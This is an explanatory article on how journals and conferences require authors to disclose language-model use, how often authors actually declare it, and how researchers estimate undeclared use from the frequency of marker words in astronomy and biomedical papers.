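# Disclosure of Language-Model Use in Scientific Submissions and the Honesty of Self-Reported Tiers

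## What journals and conferences ask authors to declare

A language model is an AI system that generates or edits text or code, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many scientific journals and conferences now ask people who submit a paper to declare whether they used one, and for what. The venue usually has only the author's word for this, so it may not be able to tell whether an author used a model without declaring it or made an inaccurate declaration.

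Rules about AI use have to cover everything from correcting punctuation to producing a proof, because researchers use language models at almost every stage of a paper. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) write for the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (*JCI*) that many, if not most, of its authors have used AI tools for tasks such as experimental design, data analysis, literature searches, writing, translation and preparing figures. Zhang (2026), writing for the large scientific publisher Elsevier in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, adds generating ideas and finding research gaps. Some uses go well beyond assistance. Jackson and colleagues mention Anthropic's discovery of a group of viral enzymes with Claude and OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids, although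 other researchers have questioned whether their own work fed into the two results.

### Why disclosure and not a ban

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). In January, the committee added a section called *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* (ICMJE, 2026), which describes language models as already ubiquitous and promising for science. The committee warns that a model's output can sound authoritative and still be wrong, incomplete or biased. A human therefore has to check the output and take responsibility for it, and authors should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose.

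A ban would also need some way to catch people who break it. *Disclosure is not documentation*, a paper on how researchers should record their AI use, describes how editorial guidance has moved away from relying solely on detection after submission. It also cautions that detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text, have limited accuracy and may be biased. Disclosure rules are also hard to enforce, since an author who used a model but didn't declare it looks the same as one who didn't use it, but they at least let honest authors comply while still using the tool.

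Outright bans are now rare. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* identifies 97 journals whose guidelines mention AI. Of these, 96 require disclosure and none prohibits AI-assisted writing, though four don't specify whether they allow it. The American Physical Society used to let authors use AI only for polishing, condensing and light editing. Knowledgespeak, a trade news service, reports that the society now allows more uses and requires detailed disclosure whenever authors use AI.

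### One submission, step by step

Suppose a researcher asks Claude to tidy the English of a draft and write the script that plots the results, then submits the paper to a medical journal that follows ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*. The journal should require the author to disclose on the submission form whether they used AI-assisted technologies to produce the work. Normally, only the journal's staff and editors see this answer. In both the cover letter to the editor and the appropriate section of the paper, the author should also describe how they used the model. Referees can read the description in the paper, as can everyone else after publication.

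Journals differ in where they ask authors to disclose AI use. *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026) asks contributors to the *American Journal of Political Science* to disclose it both in the author questionnaire and in the text or footnotes. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS) places the statement directly after the abstract and shows it to editors and referees, so authors must word it without revealing their identity. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* (Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal, 2026) covers 32 orthopaedic and general medical journals, reviewed in March and April 2026. Of the 29 with an AI policy for authors, 28 required disclosure. Eleven of these directed authors to the Methods section and four to a separate disclosure section, while the rest specified the cover letter, several places,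 or no particular place. Kelly and colleagues read only public web pages, so the questions in the submission forms may differ from the published rules.

A paper without a disclosure statement will usually go forward like any other. If only authors who used a model have to disclose, a missing statement can mean that the author used no model, that the use was exempt, or that the author did not disclose a covered use, by oversight or by choice. An editor cannot tell which from its absence alone.

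Some journals have therefore begun to require a statement from everybody. *JCI* and its sister journal now require one in every paper they publish, and Jackson and colleagues disclose in theirs that one of them used Google searches, which come with AI overviews, on 2 October 2026. The American Astronomical Society (AAS) has announced that it will require a statement for all new submissions from autumn 2026. Under such a rule, an author who used a model and writes "none" has made an inaccurate statement, though it may still be honest if the author understood the question more narrowly than the editors did.

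If undeclared use is discovered later, ICMJE lets the journal decide how to respond. It says that non-disclosure may call for corrective action and that editors may treat it as misconduct in some circumstances.

### The rules compared

Publishers rewrote many of these rules during 2026. The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, issued new guidance in August, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). The AAS posted its *Author Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Preparation* on 9 September, after members asked for clarity in a survey and in conversations with editors. BJPS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (2026) followed on 7 October. Its editors call their stance precautionary, meaning they would rather be too strict than too permissive.

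PLOS, the non-profit publisher of *PLOS Medicine*, also revised its policy this year and clarified what authors must disclose, according to its *Research integrity and publication ethics*. Routledge (2026) presented the changes to the journal's readers on 2 December in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*. PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice* sets out the duties and sanctions for all PLOS journals and contains no exemption. The source for the exemption in the revised policy is *PLOS Medicine AI Policy*, a guide by Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks.

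| | What triggers a declaration | What is exempt | What it must contain | Sanction for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Any use of AI-assisted technologies in producing the work | No exemption named | How the author used the technology; the tool and its purpose | Corrective action; possibly a finding of misconduct |
| PLOS | AI contributions to the study or to the article | Spelling, grammar and rephrasing for clarity, by Manusights' account | Tool, manner of use, how the authors checked the output, which parts it affected | Rejection, retraction or an editorial notice; possible report to the author's institution |
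| AAS | Any use of a language model in preparing the manuscript | No exemption for copy-editing | Tool and purpose | Up to retraction and a ban from AAS journals |
| BJPS | Any use in conceptualization, research or writing | No exemption named | A short statement; for complex uses also the tool, the dates and the exact prompts | Possible retraction |

Authors are most likely to meet contradictory rules about copy-editing. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* doesn't require authors to declare basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, but it does require them to declare the use of a tool that makes substantive changes to sentence structure or to the organization of a passage. Polar Research's *LLMs (such as ChatGPT) and other artificial intelligence tools* is more lenient and lets authors use a model to make their own text more concise without declaring it. The AAS accepts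 the use of a model to improve language but requires authors to disclose it.

Even a clear exemption is hard to apply. An author who asks a chatbot to correct the English in a paragraph may get back both corrected commas and rewritten sentences, and would have to compare the two versions line by line to tell whether Elsevier's exemption covers the changes. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, lists unclear criteria of this kind among the barriers to disclosure.

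Journals differ on whether authors must declare that they used a language model for translation. The AAS guidelines give the example of an astronomer who writes a paragraph in Spanish and has ChatGPT translate it into English. The astronomer must check the result and declare the use. BJPS offers a translation from German as its model of a short statement, and Elsevier also asks for a declaration. By Manusights' account, PLOS recommends one without strictly requiring it. The *Journal of Science Communication* (JCOM) goes furthest in the other direction. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* classes translation as routine editing, which needs no disclosure, and tells these authors to write a line that begins "No AI-". An author may therefore follow the rule after having a model translate the whole paper, and anyone who later counts declarations across journals will record that paper as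 one without AI.

Publishers differ even on whether disabled authors must disclose AI assistance. The AAS requires authors with dyslexia to disclose their use of AI, though not the reason for it. Elsevier exempts AI features in specialist assistive technology if they serve only accessibility.

The rules also differ on whether they cover the research as well as the manuscript. BJPS and PLOS cover both. Elsevier asks for a declaration of AI used in preparing the manuscript and a reproducible description, in the Methods section, of AI used in the research. The AAS guidelines cover only the manuscript and make no recommendation on AI in data analysis or in writing code, beyond a general expectation that authors are open about their research tools. An astronomer must therefore declare that a model polished the abstract, but the required statement does not extend to an analysis pipeline that a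 model wrote. Kelly and colleagues found a similar gap in medicine, where 41% of the journals with a policy addressed AI in data analysis.

The AAS has the most severe written policy on sanctions. It calls both undisclosed use and passing off AI-generated content as real data "fraudulent misrepresentation of original work". Sanctions can only be applied if someone detects the undisclosed use, and BJPS referees and editors may not even run a submission through Pangram, a commercial detector, because the journal forbids them to share manuscripts with any AI system.

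Authors weigh the penalties for not declaring AI use against the harm a truthful declaration can do them. Jackson and colleagues write that there should be no "penalty" for using AI. BJPS, however, strongly discourages authors from using it to produce arguments, examples or summaries of other people's work, or to improve readability. It warns that the more they do so, the more likely an editor is to reject the paper without sending it to referees (a desk rejection). A philosopher who declares heavy use will therefore probably be rejected at once, whereas any penalty for not declaring it is uncertain and would come later.

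### Computer science conferences

Disclosure rules are less developed in computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) examined 65 leading conferences from the ranking site CSRankings and found a disclosure rule at 35 of them. They collected the policies in January 2026 and revised the results in May. Of the 35 rules, 29 closely follow the policy of one of four professional societies, and 21 link to, mention or quote the policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

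The quality of the society policies therefore matters a great deal. Mohapatra and Pruthi traced the policies through archived web pages and found that each had undergone one to four minor changes since early 2023. The ACM and the Association for Computational Linguistics state clearly when authors must disclose use. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers say little more than that authors should disclose any use. None of the four gives specific guidance on which details a declaration should include.

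The ACM offers a sample sentence for disclosing that ChatGPT generated sections of the work, "including text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc." An author could paste that sentence into almost any paper and satisfy the rule, but a reader couldn't tell whether the model had drafted a caption or produced the data.

### Yes or no, free text, or a tier

A declaration can take three forms, and each allows a different kind of inaccuracy. The researcher who had Claude tidy the English and write the plotting script is again an example.

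A yes/no question about language-model use is quick to answer and the answers are easy to count, but a "yes" could mean anything from minor help to a model drafting the entire paper. The answer also depends heavily on what the author counts as use. If Claude only corrected the grammar, one researcher might tick "yes" and another "no", both in good faith.

A free-text statement can include the missing detail if the author supplies it. "We used Claude to improve the language" is true of this paper but omits the script, and only someone who knew about the script could tell that the declaration is incomplete. Loosely worded sample statements make such omissions easier. The AAS asks authors to name the tool, but one of its own samples mentions only "machine learning tools" that suggested language improvements.

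A list of tasks makes omission harder, because an author who used AI for code has to skip the "code" entry to leave it out. Another AAS sample lists tasks such as code optimization, visualization and proofreading, taken from a published taxonomy called GAIDeT. Kelly and colleagues propose that every author, not just the submitting one, sign off on an itemized list. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, objects that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped, and a list of tasks does not show that either.

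The third form is an AI-use tier, in which the author picks one of a few ordered categories, such as none, limited and extensive. Tiers keep some of the detail of free text and are as easy to count as yes/no answers, but authors must grade themselves. Whether one plotting script makes a paper's AI use "limited" or "extensive" depends on how the venue defines the tiers, and if the definitions are loose, two honest people will choose differently. Authors who expect closer scrutiny at a higher tier also have a reason to pick a lower one. PLOS, the AAS and BJPS do not ask authors to pick a tier, although the BJPS editors apply something like a sliding scale when they decide what to reject. Tiers are more common in open-source scientific software, where some projects ask contributors to choose one for each change they propose.

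## What authors declare when they are asked

Few authors declare AI use when a medical journal asks on the submission form, while a large share do when a computer science conference asks. The rates differ about tenfold. Computer scientists may use language models more, but the venues also ask in different ways, and researchers count the answers differently.

### Medical journals

In April 2024, the publisher BMJ Group began requiring authors to answer questions about AI use. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) examined the 25,114 research manuscripts submitted to 49 of its journals from April to November of that year. Authors declared AI use in 5.7% of them. The declared rate rose from 4.5% in April to 7.3% in October, according to MedPage Today's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026).

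Authors had to answer the question, so the other 23,683 manuscripts presumably came with a "no". *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, the preprint of the BMJ study, contrasts the result with surveys in which 28% to 76% of researchers said they had used AI in their research. Some of the "no" answers were probably inaccurate. The surveys don't show how many, because a researcher who has used AI at some point may submit a manuscript written without it.

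In the preprint's breakdown, 87% of the authors who declared AI use said they had used it to improve their writing, and 7.5% mentioned translation. Fewer said they had used it for the research itself: 6.1% to generate data or other output, 3.4% to search the literature and 2.2% to analyse data. Only 15 of more than 25,000 empirical studies declared help with writing code. Nearly a third of the declarations did not name a specific tool.

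Since August 2023, JAMA Network journals have required authors to say whether they used AI to create or edit their manuscript. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 2,257 of the 82,829 manuscripts that 13 of the journals received up to May 2025, or 2.7%. Their final count, reported by MedPage Today, covers more than 105,000 manuscripts up to the end of October 2025. Authors declared AI use in 3.3% of these overall, and the rate rose from 1.71% at the start of the period to 5.97% at the end.

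BMJ Group's journals passed 7% a year before the JAMA Network's approached 6%. The mix of articles does not explain this difference, because the BMJ study covers only empirical research, while the JAMA Network count includes opinion essays and letters, whose authors declare AI use more often. The odds of a declaration were 1.78 times as high for opinion essays and 1.72 times as high for letters to the editor as for original research. At rates this low, a ratio of odds is nearly the same as a ratio of rates.

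Declaration rates also vary by authors' country. At the JAMA Network, declarations were more common when the corresponding author came from a country where English is not an official language, which fits with language editing being the main declared use. At BMJ Group, however, European authors had 1.28 times the odds of declaring use that Asian authors had, and South American authors had 1.75 times. A higher declared rate can mean that a group uses models more or that it declares its use more readily, and readers can't tell which from a submission form.

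Manuscripts that JAMA Network editors rejected, or that authors withdrew before review, were more likely to contain a declaration than those the editors accepted or sent back for revision. Editors may have held the declaration against the authors, but authors who wrote weaker manuscripts may also have relied on models more, or the rejected papers may have differed in other ways. The BMJ study found no link between declarations and a journal's acceptance rate, but that rate measures how selective the journal is, not what happened to the manuscripts with a declaration.

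The share of declared uses that falls under each purpose depends on how researchers categorize the answers. Perlis and colleagues used the language model Llama 3.3 to identify categories for the count up to May 2025, in which language and editing made up 50.0% of reported uses. In the final count, correcting or refining language made up 67.7%. The share would only just have reached that level if every author who declared use after May had named language, so most of the increase probably comes from a change in the categories.

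### Two conferences, two ways of asking

Mohapatra and Pruthi searched for declarations of language-model use in 19,525 submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, and in 3,216 papers accepted at the 2025 conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). They used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract the declarations, and its results fully matched those of human readers on a sample of 100 papers. It found declarations in 64% of the ICLR submissions and 40% of the EMNLP papers.

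ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model, both in the text of the paper and in the submission form, and warned that breaking the rule could lead to desk rejection. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi, ICLR also encouraged authors to put the statement in a separate section. EMNLP authors instead filled in ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*. After some twenty questions on other matters, the checklist asks whether they used AI assistants "in your research, coding, or writing". Those who did must say whether they included information about this. They can describe the use in the checklist or point to a section of the paper. They can also answer "no" and explain why, and that answer is not grounds for rejection.

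Where the declaration appears may explain part of the gap. A separate section of the paper is easy to see, so an author who leaves it out may expect someone to notice. Authors tend to answer the last item of a long checklist quickly, and 91% of the EMNLP declarations were only one or two sentences long. At ICLR, 41% ran to a few sentences.

The counting rules also raise ICLR's rate relative to EMNLP's. An EMNLP paper counted only if the authors had ticked "yes" and described the use, either in the checklist or in the section they pointed to. For ICLR, the researchers counted any dedicated statement about AI use, even one saying that the authors had used none. The 64% is therefore not strictly a rate of declared use, but the correction is probably small, because text editing appears in 96.5% of the ICLR declarations and a statement of complete non-use names no task. If the 96.5% refers to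 all 12,577 statements, at least 62% of submissions declared actual use.

The ICLR figure also includes rejected and withdrawn papers, while the EMNLP figure covers only accepted ones. If declarations are more common among rejected papers in computer science, as they are at the JAMA Network, this difference in coverage would widen the gap further. These differences do not show whether ICLR's authors were more honest.

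### What the declarations contain

Mohapatra and Pruthi also surveyed 109 computer science researchers about which uses of language models authors need to declare. They rated 21 research tasks from 1 (no need to declare) to 5 (always declare). Their ratings were almost the opposite of what authors declare. They saw the greatest need to declare the use of a model to generate synthetic data, and little need to declare its use for text editing.

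| Task | Need to declare (1–5) | Share of ICLR declarations | Share of EMNLP declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data sets | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing a paper for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

The number of declarations for a task depends both on how many authors used a model for it and on how many of those users say so. A higher count for harmless uses than for serious ones therefore doesn't show that authors hide the serious ones. Suppose that, among 1,000 papers, 900 authors used a model for editing and 30 used one to generate data, and that two-thirds of each group declared it. There would be 600 declarations of editing and 20 of synthetic data, although both groups were equally open. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that authors may use models more often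 for editing and code because they see these uses as more appropriate. Without knowing how many authors generated synthetic data, nobody can tell how much of the mismatch comes from under-reporting.

The search also missed many of the uses that the survey participants cared about most, because the instructions to Gemini excluded language-model use that authors described only in their methods or experiments. For example, the count for synthetic data leaves out a paper if its authors reported only in the methods section that GPT-4 had generated the data set.

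*The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (Ans, Maggio and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters to include statements from methods sections. With these included, editing was still the most common use, at 55% of statements, but 24% mentioned transcription, often with the speech-to-text tool Otter.ai, and 14% mentioned data analysis. The declarations averaged 43 words and mostly used general terms such as "improve" or "enhance". Ans and colleagues call this "safe" disclosure, which may be more performative than informative.

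The strongest evidence that some declarations are a formality comes from ICLR, where Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical three-paragraph statement in 95 submissions. Overlapping authorship does not account for the repetition. According to the statement, a model polished the language and had no part in the ideas, methods or analysis, and the authors take full responsibility. Pangram, a commercial detector, flags the text as AI-generated. The authors evidently did not each write their own account. Nearly all ICLR declarations name text editing, so the statement could still be accurate for many of the 95 papers, but a reader can't tell which.

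Declarations often omit some details that readers want. In the survey, 71% of participants expected authors to accept responsibility for AI-assisted work, but only 23% of ICLR declarations and 2% of EMNLP declarations included such a statement. Almost half of the ICLR declarations listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI, which participants considered the least necessary detail.

The participants' ratings also rose by about half a point when the researchers described the model as taking the initiative and the author as checking its output only loosely. They fell by almost as much when the author led and checked closely. These are mainly the views of junior academics, since 70 of the 109 participants had at most three years of research experience. People with strong opinions on disclosure may also have been more likely to take part.

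Mohapatra and Pruthi derived three levels of disclosure from the ratings. Disclosure would be mandatory for tasks that score at least 3.5 (generating synthetic data, developing theoretical models and proposing hypotheses), recommended for tasks between 2.5 and 3.5, such as translation and coding, and optional for lower-scoring tasks, such as text editing. On their template, authors list the tasks with mandatory disclosure for which they used AI and those for which they did not. Anyone who failed to disclose such a use would therefore have to make an explicit false statement, whether deliberately or by mistake.

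ICLR now uses a very similar template. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) dates ICLR's new mandatory section to the 2027 conference. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* divides tasks into only two groups, required and recommended. Authors must declare translation and help with mathematical proofs, but declaring text editing is only recommended. Authors could therefore declare editing less often in 2027 without using models less or breaking the rule. The policy is also unclear about code, because "implement methods" is on the required list and "create or edit software code" is on the recommended one. An author whose model wrote the code for a new method could reasonably choose either.

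### Submission forms and published papers

Many studies count declarations in published papers because outsiders can't see submission forms. Ans and colleagues found declarations in 2.5% of 2,046 empirical articles from the first half of 2025, though a few of these declared no use. *Lexical Diffusion* reports that 4.4% of 633 articles published in *Ophthalmology Science* between January 2024 and May 2026 declared writing assistance. A study of nearly 2,000 radiology papers found a disclosure rate of 1.7%, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham (2025).

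These percentages measure declarations in published papers, while the similar percentages from BMJ Group and the JAMA Network measure answers on submission forms. Everyone who submits a manuscript sees the question on the form, but a declaration appears in the published literature only if the author also wrote it into the text and the paper passed review. Authors also submitted the published papers months before publication, when fewer were declaring AI use.

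Declaration rates for a single journal can differ widely. Perlis and colleagues found a rate of 4.1% in the forms for *JAMA Network Open* between September 2023 and May 2025. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, searched the acknowledgements of 7,251 articles that the journal published between January 2022 and March 2025 and found declarations of language-model help with the writing in only 15 (0.2%).

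The two rates are not directly comparable, so the twentyfold difference does not mean that authors told the editors about their AI use and then hid it from readers. Wolfrath and colleagues' study period begins more than a year and a half before the JAMA Network required declarations. They counted only help with drafting or editing the text, whereas authors also declared data analysis on the form. They searched for names such as ChatGPT and Claude, so they would miss an author who thanked "an AI tool". Declarations were also more common among rejected manuscripts, so published articles would show a lower rate even if every author repeated their declaration in print.

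Publishers can also raise the rate by giving the declaration a fixed place in the paper. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, searched 12,866 full texts from 250 engineering journals and read every document the search flagged. An estimated 1.1% of papers in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025 included a declaration of AI writing assistance. In 2025 the share was 7.0% at Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration in the manuscript, but 1.4% at both Wiley and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Without Elsevier, the overall share falls to 1.3%.

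Cokyasar concludes that the figure largely reflects where publishers ask authors to declare. This probably also helps explain why He and Bu, who relied mostly on open-access copies, found only 76 declarations in about 75,000 papers. Cokyasar's sample included subscription articles, many of them from Elsevier.

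## How undeclared use is estimated

Researchers estimate language-model use from the papers themselves, because declarations and surveys of researchers' habits do not show how much use goes undeclared. Language models favour certain words, and when those words suddenly become more common across a whole field, the size of the rise indicates how many papers a model helped to write. This works only for large collections of papers. Some people have always liked the word "pivotal", so finding it in one paper does not prove that a model helped to write it.

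### From marker words to a share of papers

The method is adapted from studies of excess deaths during the Covid pandemic, which compared actual deaths with the number predicted from earlier years. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) applied it to word frequencies in 14 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They projected each word's 2021–2022 trend forward to 2024 and found that "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. New research topics also make words surge, as "coronavirus" did during the pandemic, but nearly all the words that surged in 2024 were stylistic, such as "showcasing" and "crucial". Kobak and colleagues concluded that language models had processed at least 10% of that year's abstracts. The true share could be much higher, because the method misses any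 abstract that a model edited without adding one of these words.

In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) turned this minimum into an estimate. They first measured the share of papers that contain each of 379 marker words. For example, models use "these" more than people do. A straight line fitted to data from 2018 to 2022 predicts that 33% of biomedical abstracts would contain the word in December 2025. The actual share was 50%, so a model must have edited at least 17% of the abstracts.

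That figure is too low, because many of the abstracts that a model edited would have contained "these" anyway. Let π be the prevalence, the share of papers written with some help from a language model. Let h be the share of unassisted papers that contain the word, and m the share of assisted papers that do. The share q of all papers that contain it is then

q = (1 − π)h + πm,

and solving for the prevalence gives

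π = (q − h) / (m − h).

Nobody can observe m directly, but it cannot exceed 1, so setting it to 1 gives the lowest prevalence that fits the data. For "these", that minimum is 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%.

Using many words at once brings this minimum close to the true value, because m really is close to 1 if almost every assisted paper contains at least one word from the set. But if the set is too large, almost every unassisted paper contains one as well, and the formula divides by nearly zero. So Holzwarth and colleagues tried sets of different sizes, discarded those with large statistical errors and kept the one that gave the highest result. In simulated data, where they knew the prevalence, the estimate was off by less than two percentage points. For full biomedical papers, the estimate is 52% for 2024, 77% for 2025 and 89% for December 2025.

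Another way to find m is to have a language model produce sample texts and count the words in them. Liang et al. (2025) used this method to estimate that models had modified up to 22% of computer science papers. The estimate depends heavily on which prompts and models researchers use to produce the samples. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two such studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024, which estimated 18% and 35%.

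### Counting words in astronomy papers

In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) applied Holzwarth and colleagues' method to the full text of astronomy papers. The marker words gave a prevalence of 47% for 2025. Ten neutral words, including "galaxy" and "temperature", gave 51%, which is a serious problem for the method because there is no reason to expect language models to favour those words.

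The cause is longer papers. The median main text of an astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025. A word that occurs on average once in every 5,000 words will appear at least once in 59% of papers of the 2015 length and 72% of papers of the 2025 length. If the projection doesn't account for this growth, the formula gives a prevalence of 32% for a word unrelated to language models.

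The same problem may have raised the biomedical estimate of 89%, but it can't account for most of it. Holzwarth and colleagues also ran their analysis on random 255-word passages, so that the length of the paper made no difference. In December 2025 they found signs of language-model use in 68% of passages from Discussion sections and 32% of passages from Methods sections. Since a paper counts as assisted if any of its passages is, the true prevalence was probably at least two-thirds.

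Saad and Ting avoid the problem by measuring how often marker words occur relative to the length of the text. They analysed 207,111 papers that astronomers posted to the preprint server arXiv between January 2015 and June 2026. In the main sections of each paper, they counted occurrences of 38 marker words, from rare ones such as "delve" to common ones such as "robust".

Their statistical model is a mixture of two groups of papers, unassisted and assisted. The expected number of marker words in a paper is

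- μ₀ = L × exp(β + b + g) if the paper is unassisted
- μ₁ = μ₀ × exp(δ + v) if the paper is assisted

L is the length of the text, β sets the general rate of marker words, b adjusts that rate for the subfield, and g adjusts it for gradual change over time. The excess, exp(δ + v), is how many times as many marker words an assisted paper contains on average, and it can vary by quarter (δ) and subfield (v). Counts follow a negative binomial distribution around these averages, which allows for authors who like such words. Saad and Ting set π, the probability that a paper is assisted, to zero before 2020, so that the earlier papers show how astronomers wrote without language models. They estimate π for each quarter from 2020 on.

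Word counts alone cannot determine π. If marker words are twice as common as expected, language models may have helped with every paper and doubled the rate in each, or helped with a quarter of the papers and raised the rate fivefold in those. When Saad and Ting ran the mixture on the neutral words with no other information, it put 57% of papers in the assisted group.

To constrain the estimate, Saad and Ting searched every paper for a statement that its authors had used a language model, excluding mentions of the Gemini telescopes and colleagues named Claude. They read the evidence for each match and kept 392 declared papers for the analysis, none from before 2023. These papers contain marker words at 2.6 to 6.8 times the background rate, but neutral words at only 1.05 to 1.2 times. The mixture model bases its excess word rates largely on this declared set, so it can no longer fit a small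 drift in vocabulary as light assistance in half the papers.

The papers without a declaration need different treatment. If Saad and Ting had counted them all as unassisted, they would have assumed away the undeclared use that they wanted to measure. They treat these papers as unlabelled instead. Let ρ be the declaration probability, the chance that an author who used a language model says so, and let p₀(K) and p₁(K) be the probabilities of finding K marker words in an unassisted and an assisted paper. The two kinds of paper then enter the calculation as

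- declared: πρ × p₁(K)
- silent: (1 − π) × p₀(K) + π(1 − ρ) × p₁(K)

The second line covers both reasons an author might not declare use. The author may have used no language model, with probability 1 − π, or may have used one without saying so, with probability π(1 − ρ). The number of marker words then makes one explanation or the other more likely.

### The chance that an author declares

A paper contains a true declaration of use only if the author used a language model and said so. The declared rate is therefore the prevalence of use, π, multiplied by the probability that a user declares it, ρ, so dividing the declared rate by π gives ρ.

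For 2025, Saad and Ting estimate a prevalence of 54% and find declarations in 0.81% of papers. That makes ρ 0.0081 / 0.54, or about 1.5%, which is one declaration for about every 66 papers with a trace of a language model. The prevalence was at least 36% in every variant they tried, and at 36% ρ would be 2.25%, or one declaration for about every 44 such papers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* cites a similar ratio from He and Bu, who found that in early 2025 about 40 journal papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

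Because ρ is so low, the absence of a declaration is almost no evidence that a paper was written without a language model. The estimated chance that a 2025 astronomy paper had help from one falls only from 54% to 53.6% when a reader finds no declaration.

The declaration probability, ρ, seems to be rising. Saad and Ting counted 38 declarations in 2024, 153 in 2025 and 175 in the first half of 2026, while their estimate of prevalence rose from 20% to 54% to 87%. If astronomers posted papers at a steady pace, ρ rose from about 1% to 1.5% to 2%. Saad and Ting nevertheless write that the gap is not closing, and in percentage points it widened, as the share of papers with undeclared use rose from about 20% to about 85%.

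The count of declarations is also uncertain. To check the scan, Saad and Ting had a language model look for missed declarations at the end of 150 randomly chosen silent papers, and it found none. With 95% confidence, the scan therefore misses declarations in fewer than 2% of papers. But 2% is more than twice the declared rate. In the worst case, 2.8% of papers would contain a declaration, ρ would be about 5%, and there would be one declaration for every 19 papers with a trace, rather than one for every 66. Most users would still be silent. Authors may also have declared their use on a journal's submission form, which a preprint does not show.

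### How far the estimate could move

The 54% estimate has a statistical error of plus or minus eight percentage points. A larger uncertainty comes from the background, the rate at which astronomers would use marker words today if language models did not exist. Nobody has been able to observe that rate since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so every estimate of this kind has to assume it.

Saad and Ting tried three assumptions about how common marker words would have become without language models. These words were already becoming more common before 2020, and the main estimate assumes that rise continued in a straight line, which accounts for part of the later increase. Holding this background at its 2020 level attributes all later growth to language models and gives the highest prevalence. Letting it follow the drift of the neutral words gives a result in between. The alternatives raise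 the main estimate by as much as 26 percentage points and never lower it, so the prevalence could be as high as 80%, with a ρ of 1%.

The calibration could also be off, because authors who declare their use may write differently from those who don't. Those who declare may, for instance, have relied more heavily on the model. If declared papers contain marker words at twice the rate of undeclared assisted papers, the estimated prevalence for 2025 rises by 22 points, since it takes more lightly edited papers to account for the same total of marker words. If they contain them at half the rate, the estimate falls by only four points. The result also depends on which marker words are counted. In a comparable run, a list of 34 words that Saad and Ting drew from astronomy papers gave a prevalence 13 points higher than the borrowed list did. Most of these alternatives would raise the main estimate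 of undeclared use.

Marker words are also becoming weaker evidence of language-model use. In 2023, assisted astronomy papers contained 3.5 times as many marker words as the background rate would predict, but by 2026 the ratio had fallen to 1.5. Use of "delve" has been falling since mid-2024, after the word became famous as a sign of ChatGPT, while "underscore" and "notably" were still rising in 2026. A method that assumes a fixed excess of marker words would wrongly show a decline in language-model use as that excess shrinks.

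Saad and Ting let the excess change over time, but this makes recent estimates depend more on the declared papers. They tested the method by raising the number of marker words in a known fraction of pre-2020 papers and checking whether it recovered that fraction. With an excess of 2.5 or more, its estimates were within two or three points. At 1.5, its estimates varied widely unless some of the altered papers had declarations, and even then the average could be off by up to six points. The 87% estimate for early 2026 is therefore less reliable than the 54% estimate for 2025.

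### Estimates from other fields

In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) searched the database Dimensions, across all fields of research, for articles whose full text contained at least two of eight marker words, including "crucial", "pivotal" and "noteworthy". Before 2023, the number of such articles had never grown by more than 11.5% in a year. Two more years of growth at that rate would have produced about 849,000 in 2024, but there were 1.58 million. The surplus equals 12% of all articles that year. Colour words such as "red" and "blue" showed almost no surplus.

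This estimate is cautious because it assumes rapid growth even without language models and leaves out assisted papers that lack two of the words. Gray also searched another database, Web of Science, and found that 1,551 of about 2.6 million articles from 2024 disclosed use. That is 0.06% of the articles, and one disclosure for every 200 articles with a trace. Both numbers in this last ratio are too low, because a database search misses many declarations and the method misses many assisted papers.

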